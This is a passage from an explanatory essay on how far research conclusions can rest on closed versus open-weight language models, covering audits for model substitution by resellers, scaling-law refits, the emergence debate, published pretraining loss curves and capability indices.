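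There is some evidence that sellers misname models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, often to people in countries where the makers do not offer them. The researchers found 17 such services in the code of 187 research papers. They tested eight models on three of the services, using a fingerprinting method that identifies a model from its answers to chosen questions. Eleven of the 24 model-service combinations failed this test.

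Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% on a set of medical exam questions through Google's own API and about 37% through the three resellers. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an unreliable service could also cause a low score, and that a fingerprint matching another model is evidence of substitution but not proof.

### An audit that allows for honest differences

Honest hosts also fail the simple version of the test, in which an auditor compares a host with one reference setup. They use different default temperatures, repetition penalties and weight precisions, and they add system prompts, usually without saying so. The auditor could mistake any of these for a different model.

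Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed an audit that allows for such choices. They reason that a host's settings shift all of its answers in a similar way, whereas a substitute model adds individual answers that look out of place. The auditor sends, say, 200 ordinary prompts to the host, then uses a local copy of the named model to measure how surprising each token in the returned text is.

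The surprise of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability. Let s_t(T) be the surprise of token t when the local copy runs at temperature T, H_t(T) the average surprise the model itself would expect at that point, and σ_t²(T) the variance. The score of a whole answer is:

z(T) = Σ [s_t(T) − H_t(T)] / √[Σ σ_t²(T)]

An answer typical of the model scores near 0. Suppose an answer has 30 tokens, and at each position the model gives its first choice a probability of 0.6, its second 0.3 and its third 0.1. On average, the model's own answers would contain 18 first choices, 9 second and 3 third, which gives z = 0. An answer from another model with 12 first choices, 9 second and 9 third would have a z of about 3.5.

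The auditor then finds the temperature that best fits the whole batch of answers by trying every value from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and keeping the one at which the scores add up closest to zero. This corrects for an honest host's use of a high temperature, which would otherwise make all its answers look too surprising, but a few answers from another model will still stand out.

Next, the auditor counts the answers with z above 3. If the scores followed a normal distribution exactly, a batch of 200 answers from an honest host would contain about 0.3 such answers on average. In practice, honest hosts produce more, because a temperature adjustment cannot fully account for a repetition penalty or a system prompt.

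To set the threshold, Mei and colleagues ran the named model themselves in 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and simulated many honest audits of each. For each configuration, they found the count that 95% of the audits did not exceed, and took the largest of these counts as the threshold. The threshold was 5 to 8 answers out of 200. The audit flags a host only if its count exceeds the threshold.

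### How well the audit works

Mei and colleagues tested the method on two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, using 26 ordinary hosts. They requested answers of up to 30 tokens at a fixed temperature, and answers of up to 400 tokens with the host's default settings. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% for every host.

Without repetition penalties in its list of legitimate configurations, the audit would have flagged the service of Qwen's own developer 26.9% of the time on short answers, compared with at most 3.5% when the list included them.

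In the substitution tests, the researchers mixed real answers from other models into the named model's answers. The table shows the audit's power, meaning the share of audits that flagged the mixture, when a substitute model wrote 10% of 200 answers.

| Named model | Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from an outside host | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 0.42 | 0.00 |
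| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Qwen3.8-27B | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The audit's power was at least 0.69 in 13 of the 16 conditions. The other three all involve Qwen3.6-27B, the previous version of the named model. When this model's long answers came from its developer's own service, only 7% of audits flagged the substitution, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers replaced. But audits usually detected the same model when another company hosted it, so detection depends on the substitute's settings as well as its weights.

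These results call for some caution. Mei and colleagues work at a company, TokenRhythm Technologies. They report that the two rival audits had no power in the same short-answer tests, but they tested their own adaptations of those audits. They also classified hosts as honest based on published information and a short check of the temperature setting, so they could not be certain that all 26 served the right model.

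A flag also does not prove that the host substituted another model. One host that openly adds its own system prompt failed 79% of the audits with short answers and 99% of those with long ones, though it may well have served the right model. An audit costs under 16 cents in API fees and takes a few minutes on one GPU, so auditors can afford to repeat it, and they can investigate the host's settings if they get a flag.

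Outsiders cannot run such an audit on a closed model, because the audit scores text with the named model's own weights. A short list of token probabilities would be a poor replacement. When the researchers used only the 20 most likely tokens at each position, the audit's power on long Qwen answers fell from 0.69 to 0.08. Outsiders can compare a reseller's version of a closed model with the maker's API, as the study of unofficial services did, but they have no independent copy to check that API against.

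### What the weights do not show about the training data

A perfectly repeatable score can still be misleading if the test questions were in the model's training data. Suppose the museum question comes from a public benchmark and appeared in the training data with its answer. The model may then answer "1962" in every run, whether or not it could have found the date in a document. The weights don't include a list of the training texts, so checking for this requires the training data, which most makers of open-weight models withhold.

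Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, argues that an accuracy figure mixes recall of familiar material with reasoning, and that harder questions alone do not separate the two. Akimitsu therefore wrote 60 graduate-level economics problems, each in two versions, one with an irrelevant passage and one without. The passage does not change the correct answer, but it lowered the accuracy of 38 models by 12.3 points on average. Prior exposure is unlikely to explain accuracy on either version, since the problems appear in no public source.

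A private test is harder for others to repeat. Akimitsu published the design and the analysis code, but researchers who want the problems must ask for them and agree not to republish them or train models on them. Akimitsu also sent the problems to the models through OpenRouter, so the hosting companies received them. An evaluator who runs downloaded weights on their own hardware can test a model without sending the problems to any outside company.

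## Can architectures and model sizes be compared when some models are closed?

An evaluator can compare two closed products by giving both the same test, but explaining the difference in their scores is much harder. To attribute that difference to model size or architecture, the evaluator has to know what else differs between the models.

### What has to stay the same

A score depends on the model's architecture and size, its training data, the amount of computation used in training, any tuning after the main training, the harness and the test. To attribute a difference in scores to one of these, an evaluator must hold the others constant or measure and correct for their differences. The table compares two products tested on *Agents' Last Exam*, the test of long professional tasks.

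| | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and size | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Training data | Anthropic's own mix, details undisclosed | OpenAI's own mix, details undisclosed |
| Training computation | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Later tuning | Anthropic's methods | OpenAI's methods |
| Harness | Claude Code, with Opus 4.8 answering flagged requests | Codex |
| Test | 152 public tasks | The same tasks |
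| Pass rate | 22.0% | 24.0% |

Only the tasks match. Even a gap of 20 points would not show which model is larger, because better data or tuning can make up for size. (Differences in evaluation code and leaked test questions add to the uncertainty, for open models too.)

The way evaluators have to test a closed model can also bias comparisons of model size. A direct test of grammar compares the probabilities a model gives to a correct sentence and an almost identical incorrect one. If a closed model doesn't provide these probabilities, the evaluator has to ask it which sentence is correct. Michaelov and colleagues point out that this is a different task, and cite research suggesting that it favors larger and more heavily tuned models. A large closed model could therefore score higher than a small open one when both are asked, even if they write equally grammatical text.

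### What the makers disclose

In 2021, OpenAI sold four versions of GPT-3, called Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci, without stating their sizes. Leo Gao of EleutherAI, a research group that builds open language models, estimated the sizes in *On the Sizes of OpenAI API Models* (2021). OpenAI's GPT-3 paper had reported benchmark scores for eight models of known size. Gao ran some of the same benchmarks through the API and compared the scores. Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci scored closest to the models with about 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, respectively.

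Gao called this suggestive but not conclusive. OpenAI later published an index of its models for researchers, which listed sizes close to Gao's estimates for Babbage, Curie and Davinci.

The method worked because OpenAI had published scores for a family of similar models. Its API also returned token probabilities at the time, which a program published by EleutherAI used to measure how well GPT-3 predicted any text the user supplied. Neither condition holds for today's leading closed models.

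In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, architecture, training computation and data, citing competition and safety. Michaelov and colleagues write that very little is known about the design and training of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Anyone can determine the size of an open-weight model by downloading its weights and counting them.

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published a new kind of record, showing how well successive models predicted text before any later tuning. Interpreting these records requires some knowledge of what researchers have learned from models they could control.

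### Families of models built for comparison

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by training the models themselves and changing one thing at a time. For *Pythia* (2023), Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the same public text in the same order. They saved 154 checkpoints of each model.

This let them go back to a late checkpoint, replace masculine pronouns with feminine ones in the last 7% of the training text, and resume training from there. The resulting models showed less gender stereotyping on the test they targeted. Because the rest of the training was the same, the researchers could attribute the improvement to the pronoun change. Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic can run this experiment on those companies' closed models, because it requires the checkpoint, the remaining training text and the training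 code.

The fixed training order also let the researchers test whether a model is more likely to memorize text that appears late in training. They found little difference, as the passages the models could reproduce were spread about evenly across training.

Each of these models came from a single training run. A random seed sets the initial weights and the order of the data, so a difference between two models could be partly due to chance. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues measured this effect in *PolyPythias* (2025). They trained models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine new seeds per size, which made 50 runs including the originals.

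Most runs developed in very similar ways whatever the seed, but the researchers also found outliers. A comparison of two architectures based on one run of each will be misleading if either run is an outlier. Users of a closed product normally see the result of only one run, and they cannot tell how typical it was.

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), Springer, Goyal and colleagues applied the same fine-tuning to saved checkpoints of Ai2's one-billion-parameter OLMo model. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens did more than 2% worse on several standard benchmarks than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. Comparing two finished commercial models could not have shown this, because they would differ in much more than the amount of training text. With the newer Olmo 3, researchers can try similar experiments on a 32-billion-parameter model.

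Open recipes and data collections also let researchers separate improvements in models from improvements in data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using many combinations of public training recipes, from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and public text collections, all dating from 2019 to 2025. Because the models were trained on different kinds of text, the researchers could not fairly compare how well each predicted one fixed text, so they used the average of ten fairly easy benchmarks.

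Newer data reduced the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and newer model recipes by a factor of 3.7. The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent. Adding their separate effects explained 88% of the variation in scores.

Research on architectures still matters. Patel and Han think its main contribution was to make much larger training runs possible, which experiments with small models cannot measure. They also suspect that careful data selection helps small models more than large ones.

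The main weakness of all these experiments is their small size. Patel and Han's largest runs used 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, while DeepMind's Chinchilla (2022) used nearly 60,000 times as many. Even a modest increase in size can change the result. Ai2's *DataDecide* (2025) trained models on 25 data collections and tested whether small models could identify the better of two collections. Rankings from models with 150 million parameters were wrong in about one in five comparisons for models with one billion, which are less than seven times as large.

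### A formula for size and data

Researchers use scaling laws to try to extend such comparisons to larger models. These laws predict a model's loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to each token that actually comes next in a text. A lower loss means better predictions. In the museum example, "1962" had a probability of 0.6, so the loss on that token is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51. At a probability of 0.9, it would be about 0.11.

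Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind used this formula in their 2022 paper on Chinchilla, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the predicted loss.
- N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens.
- E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data. Some of it is unavoidable, because the next word in a text is often truly uncertain.
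- A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size. The exponent α determines how fast it shrinks as the model grows.
- B/D^β is the extra loss that comes from limited data, and β determines how fast that shrinks.

Researchers fit the values of A, B, E, α and β to the results of many training runs. These values apply to one architecture, one kind of text and one way of training. A different architecture may have different values, and finding them takes a new set of runs.

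The formula also helps choose a model's size. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so with a fixed compute budget, a larger model has to be trained on less text. The DeepMind team estimated the best balance between model size and amount of text in three ways, including fitting this formula.

DeepMind did not publish the results of its individual runs, but its paper included a chart of them. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI recovered the data from the chart's image file for *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). Each point's position gave the model's size and training computation, and its color gave the loss. They then refitted the formula to about 240 points.

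| | DeepMind's fit | Re-analysis |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Best size for Chinchilla's budget | About 40 billion parameters | About 72 billion parameters |

DeepMind's numbers did not fit its own data points well. They also conflicted with the paper's other two methods and with Chinchilla itself, which has 70 billion parameters. The published error ranges were far too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such ranges would have required more than 600,000 training runs, and DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500. Their new fit agreed with the other two methods.

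So outsiders could check the curve, the error ranges and whether the three methods agreed, but not whether DeepMind had measured each loss correctly. They also could not recover runs that the chart left out, and reading a loss from a color is imprecise. Nor could they tell why the original fit had gone wrong. The Chinchilla team itself found that its fitting program had stopped too early because the team had averaged the errors over the points instead of adding them up.

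With the corrected numbers, the formula predicts a loss of 2.00 for Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, and 1.97 for Chinchilla. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters but was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about the same amount of compute. Gopher's limited size adds 0.050 to its predicted loss, and its limited data adds 0.132. For Chinchilla, the two terms are 0.082 and 0.075. Anyone who guessed from the losses which model was larger would have picked the wrong one, so Gao's method works only if the models being matched had similar training.

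Later work has mostly supported the Chinchilla paper's main conclusion that model size and training data should grow at about the same rate. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues found in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) that Chinchilla's parameter counts can be read in ways that differ by up to about 15%, but the choice of reading hardly affected the conclusion.

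A larger disagreement concerned an earlier scaling law from OpenAI, which had recommended using much more of any increase in computing budget to make models larger. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) trained their own models on public text and changed one detail of the procedure at a time. Three details that no chart could have revealed explained the gap: how OpenAI had counted the computation in the last layer, how long it took to raise the learning rate to its full value, and whether the optimizer's settings suited each model's size.

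### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Loss usually falls smoothly as models grow, but benchmark scores sometimes stay near zero and then rise sharply. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) describes many such cases. It calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from the smaller models.

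*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, argued that the scoring rule often creates the jump in ability. Suppose a grader accepts a ten-token answer only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of a correct answer is p¹⁰.

| Probability of each correct token | Loss per token | Chance that all ten are right |
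|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 2.8% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 10.7% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 34.9% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 59.9% |

The model improves steadily in the first column, while the score in the last column barely moves at first and then climbs quickly. A small test makes the jump look even sharper. A model with a true accuracy of 0.1% would score zero on a 100-question test about nine times out of ten.

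Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, occurred under two scoring rules. One required an exact match, and the other gave credit only if the model ranked the right option first. When they gave partial credit for GPT-3's arithmetic answers, performance improved gradually with model size instead of jumping. Their larger tests also showed that the smaller models could get a few answers right.

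The analysis of multiple-choice questions switched to the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer. It used LaMDA, a closed model from Google, which was possible only because BIG-Bench had published LaMDA's outputs.

Without token probabilities, measuring a 0.1% success rate to within a tenth of its value takes about 100 successes, or about 100,000 attempts at a single question.

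Predicting a model's multiple-choice score from its size requires the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the right one. In 2024, Schaeffer and colleagues examined five families of open models to find out why these scores are so hard to predict. A larger model can give the right option a higher probability than a smaller model does and still choose a wrong option, if the wrong option's probability has risen more.

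Sudden changes can still matter. Someone who needs a correct sum cannot use one that is nine-tenths correct, so for that person the sharp rise in the last column is real. Work cited by Michaelov and colleagues has found that models can also change abruptly on the inside during training. Researchers need checkpoints to see this, because they cannot tell from a finished model when it acquired an ability.

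### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's own loss measurements. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed that developers use loss to compare models and agree on shared safety standards. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so "log-perplexity" and loss mean the same thing. The measurements cover base models, which have finished pretraining (the long first stage in which they learn to predict text) but have had no later tuning.

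Two days later, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, analyzed the record in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* describes 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same code from OpenAI's codebase, which OpenAI had kept out of training. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that date and by 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast. The fit leaves out an unreleased internal OpenAI model.

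The typical probability that a model assigned to the correct next token rose by about 2% a year at the old rate and 17% at the new one. The scaling law above would normally predict that progress slows down. If size and data grow by a steady percentage each year, the two loss terms they control each shrink by a constant percentage, so loss falls by less each year.

Outsiders can check only part of this.

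| Question | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|
| Do the two lines fit the published points? | Yes |
| Did OpenAI measure the losses correctly? | No, they would need the base models and the code |
| Did any of the test code get into the training data? | No |
| Would other kinds of text show the same break? | Not for OpenAI's models |
| How much computation did each model use? | No, the chart does not include it |

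Changing the tokenizer can change a model's loss even if its predictions are equally good, because loss is averaged per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 60. If one tokenizer splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 90, the losses per token are 0.60 and 0.67. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, relays a concern that the chart may not correct for this. On METR's line, the loss fell by only about 0.07 from late 2022 to February 2026, so an uncorrected change could distort much of the early record. It would not explain a break in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again around then.

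The choice of test text also affects comparisons. *Paloma* (Bhagia, Hofmann and colleagues, 2023) tests language models on more than 500 kinds of text, from newspapers to Reddit forums, rather than assume that results on one kind carry over to others. The philosopher Toby Ord has objected that recent models train on more code, so a test on code could exaggerate their progress. He also suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts that, but notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small.

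Open-weight models provide some indirect evidence. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov measured the loss of the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models on web text, code and a mixture of other material, all newer than the models' training data, and adjusted for differences between tokenizers. Losses on the three types of material were strongly correlated, though losses on individual collections of text sometimes agreed less well. The correlation weakens Ord's first objection, but it does not show that OpenAI left its mix of training data unchanged. OpenAI's test code is also a much narrower sample than Ivanov's.

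Even if every measurement is right, the cause of the break is uncertain. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that delayed work can largely explain it. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem, applied the research it had accumulated in that time and used the extra computation it now had. Its president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming together. If gw is right, the steep line could be a period of catching up, which would make it a poor guide to 2027.

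A simple test would be to plot the losses against training computation. Larger training runs would explain the break if the new models fell on the same curve as the old ones, but if they fell below it, OpenAI would have found better data or methods. Raschka (2026) asked for this plot in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, but OpenAI has not published the figures needed to make it.

Anthropic published its own loss curve on December 4. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But readers cannot use the two charts to decide which company has the better base model. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports from Kaplan's post that each company measured loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

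Kaplan stresses that loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model practices tasks such as writing code and solving science problems. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. This is one of the few cases in which published figures narrow down the cause of a difference between closed models. If the base models were about equally good, most of the improvement must have come afterward. The figures still do not separate the effect of the training from the effect of the longer reasoning that o3 does before it answers.

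### Trends inferred from released models

A comparison can be useful without explaining why one system performs better. Someone choosing a product wants to know which one works better, and public scores can often show that even when the makers disclose nothing.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index is the best-known example. It combines 37 benchmarks, by the count of Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. Few models have taken all of them, so Epoch AI estimates a capability C for each model, and a difficulty D and a slope s for each benchmark, that best reproduce the known scores:

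Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Because each benchmark has its own difficulty, two models can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks, as long as results from other models link those benchmarks. Epoch AI's scale sets GPT-5 at 150 and places Gemini 3 Pro at 153.1 (interval 151.3 to 155.1) and GPT-5.2 Pro at 155.1 (interval 153.0 to 157.2). The intervals overlap, so the order of those two is uncertain, but both are clearly ahead of o3 at 147.1.

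Trends over many models are often more reliable than individual scores. METR's "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes half the time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside analysis, recalculated these horizons to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were much less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could make them too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. The analysis could not test whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could affect even the doubling rate. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data.

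*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, used about 100 released models to show that such trends can also predict performance. A few underlying factors explained most of the differences between benchmark scores. The researchers could accurately predict from simpler tests how well models such as GPT-4 would perform as agents, without training any models or knowing GPT-4's size.

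Identifying the cause of these trends is harder. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three estimates of how long better methods take to halve the cost of reaching a given level of performance: 8, 6 and 7½ months. The last estimate uses only open models and subtracts the effect of falling hardware prices. The three estimates are close, but Patel and Han's controlled experiment suggests slower progress. If the gains it found from data and from models multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or a halving every 13 months.

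Both kinds of estimate could be right. Patel and Han trained only very small models, and some improvements may help only at a larger scale. Alternatively, the trends among released models may include the effects of other changes, such as tuning aimed at the benchmarks. A trend line cannot separate these effects because they all change together in real products.

Ivanov fitted each model's score on Epoch AI's index to its base model's loss and its release date. Among models with the same loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models as a whole gained 13.3 points a year, so about half the progress came from something other than a lower pretraining loss. Ivanov could do this analysis only because the base models' weights were public, and does not know whether the result holds for closed models.

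Later training is the most obvious explanation for that other half, but the release date is a proxy for everything that improved over those 18 months, including longer reasoning and training on tasks that resemble the benchmarks. Loss is also an imperfect measure. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable.

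Epoch AI had the same difficulty explaining why progress sped up in 2024. The change coincided with the first reasoning models, but also with more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer. Three of the four measures it examined showed the acceleration. The exception was based on a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions, which would mean the acceleration was partly specific to certain kinds of task.

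Looking at one company at a time can change the explanation for a trend. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* separates the index by developer and finds that the 2024 acceleration was almost entirely OpenAI's. Anthropic's rate of improvement did not change then, but it about doubled in late 2025. Many people attribute the later change to AI agents that help Anthropic's researchers, while nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI. The published scores are consistent with both explanations, and Anthropic's loss curve covers only the stage before reinforcement learning. Telling them apart would require knowing how much reinforcement learning each Claude model received and how much agents contributed to its development.

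## Which conclusions can rest on a closed system, and what access would support more?

Some conclusions can rest on a closed system as well as on an open one. If a researcher claims only that a system solved a problem once, and anyone can check the solution, access to the weights wouldn't strengthen the claim. But to claim that the system solved it because of its architecture, the researcher needs information that the makers of closed systems withhold.

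Michaelov and colleagues sort research claims by the access an outsider needs to support them. The table gives their verdicts, with examples based on the museum question.

| Claim | Example | Closed system | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence proof | The system gave the right year at least once | Enough | Enough |
| Checkable solution | The answer is 1962, as the town's records confirm | Enough | Enough |
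| Evaluation | The model answers 80% of such questions correctly | Only if the version stays fixed | Enough |
| Comparison | One model answers more of them than another | Only if, in addition, the evaluator can separate the model from the parts around it | Enough |
| Explaining behavior from outputs | The model prefers whichever date comes first on the page | Only if, in addition, the maker supplies missing information such as token probabilities | Enough |
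| Explaining behavior from internal calculations | Certain activations lead the model to write "1926" | Not enough | Sometimes enough, but may also require the training data or code |

An existence proof needs only one success, and it remains valid after the maker retires the model, as long as readers trust the record. But it doesn't establish a success rate, since a product that writes "1962" once in a hundred attempts would pass. A single case matters more when the output is harmful, because one documented case in a product with hundreds of millions of users can be reason enough to act.

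An evaluation is supposed to predict how a system will perform next time, so it fails if the maker changes the system in between. The framework's summary lists changing versions as the only problem for evaluations, but its discussion of hidden components treats those as a threat too. Both can be right, because some evaluations concern a product and others the model inside it. If the version stayed fixed, an evaluator could report that one product scores 80% and another 70% without knowing why. For example, Vals AI's two GPQA Diamond scores for Claude Fable 5, with and without a fallback, are both fair measurements of a product, but neither measures the model.

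To explain a model's behavior, researchers often need to know what probabilities it assigns to answers it did not give. In one of the paper's examples, Marissa has forgotten her pillow on a camping trip and fills an old sweater with something instead. A model that keeps track of the physical world should give "leaves" a higher probability than "water", even if its first choice is another word. The text output shows only the first choice. Asking the model to state its probabilities in words does not solve this, because the numbers it writes may not match the ones it computes. A doctor who wants to know how much probability a model assigns to the second most likely diagnosis would have the same problem.

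The conclusions about open-weight models hold mainly for evaluators who run the weights themselves. Epoch AI and Higton and colleagues found differences between hosting companies and within individual ones, which suggests that renting an open-weight model from a host does not solve the problem of changing versions, although Michaelov and colleagues write that it does.

### A checklist for papers

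Michaelov and colleagues also wrote a checklist that authors could submit with a paper. It asks whether any main result depends on a model behaving similarly in future. If so, authors must say whether readers can identify the exact system, whether it is stable and whether others can access it. They must also show that they have enough information about the model to support the claim.

Researchers who used a chat app or an API would generally have to answer no to the question about stability, unless the maker guarantees that the filters, decoding method and everything else will stay fixed. Those who answer no can justify their choice. For instance, a study of how people use ChatGPT has to use ChatGPT. Michaelov and colleagues want reviewers to treat an unjustified conclusion as valid grounds for rejection.

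The checklist would have exposed some of the problems in earlier studies. The April 2026 paper that found doctoral students better than "generative AI" at certain exam questions had tested only GPT-4o, so the checklist would have required a narrower claim or a defense of the broad one. It would have helped less with the 35 of 85 software engineering papers that Angermeir and colleagues found without code or data. The guidance calls for code only where possible, and many of those papers could have satisfied the checklist on model choice and still been impossible to repeat.

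### A result that anyone can check

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) describes how Alpöge found it with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean community certified it the next day, after several independent checks.

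A proof checker starts from a short list of axioms and accepts a line only if it follows from the axioms and earlier lines by fixed rules. People still have to read the final statement to confirm that it is the Riemann hypothesis, and check that nobody added an axiom. The proof would be just as certain if Anthropic retired the model or revealed that three other models had helped, because the check doesn't depend on who or what wrote the lines. A second team can repeat the check by running the file.

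The proof does not show how much Claude, its harness and the mathematician Levent Alpöge each contributed. Alpöge guided the approach at first, then reported that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). To separate their contributions, someone would have to repeat the search with a different mathematician, model or harness. The proof also gives no success rate, so it is weak evidence about how Claude would do on the next famous conjecture.

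Multiplying two numbers confirms that they are factors of a third, however someone found them. Few tasks have such a reliable check. Software tests are weaker, because a program can pass them all and still contain a mistake. A summary of a medical trial has no automatic check, so a reader who cannot verify each summary has to rely on the system's track record, and measuring that involves all the difficulties of evaluation.

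### Should researchers have to compare their work with closed models?

Researchers usually compare a new method with a baseline, an existing system that it should beat. In 2023 Anna Rogers, a researcher in language processing, argued that closed models make bad baselines. Willison (2023), in *Closed AI Models Make Bad Baselines*, quotes Rogers's proposed rule that anything that is not open and reasonably reproducible "cannot be considered a requisite baseline".

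The word "requisite" makes this a modest rule. Authors may still compare their method with GPT-4, but reviewers cannot require them to. Rogers's essay also makes the much stronger claim that scientists cannot meaningfully study closed models at all. ACL Rolling Review, which organizes peer review for the main language processing conferences, applies the modest rule by telling reviewers not to ask for closed baselines. In early 2026, Michaelov and colleagues knew of no other research venue with a policy on closed models.

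Psychologists increasingly use language models as research tools, so they face a similar choice. In *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility*, McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues (2026) urge psychologists to prioritize open models and standardize how they report model use.

A common argument for studying closed systems is that most people use them, so a science that left them out would ignore the systems with the greatest effect on society. Michaelov and colleagues accept this, and advise researchers who study how AI affects people to focus on deployed products and explain the choice. This does not really conflict with the advice to psychologists. An open-weight model is the better choice for classifying interview transcripts, because that work needs a stable instrument. But someone who studies whether conversations with ChatGPT change people's political opinions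 needs ChatGPT, including its hidden instructions and filters, because those are part of what people talk to.

The other reply is that closed systems are the most capable. Michaelov and colleagues argue that high reported scores do not by themselves justify choosing a closed model, because the comparisons behind them are unreliable. This unreliability is a good reason to distrust a gap of two or three points, but their argument seems too strict as a general rule. When several evaluators using different tests find the same large gap between two products, a researcher who only needs a good tool can reasonably act on it.

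Capability also matters when the aim is to show that AI can do something at all. A survey of what AI can do in mathematics would have missed the proof of the Riemann hypothesis if it had left out closed systems. Michaelov and colleagues also allow for this use. They suggest comparing open models with a closed system's score, treated as an upper reference point that may change, as translation researchers have long done with Google Translate.

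### What does a lag of three months imply?

The strength of the argument from capability depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimated the gap using Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score.

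On December 3, 2026, the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had a score of 368. The best open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323 and was 177 days behind.

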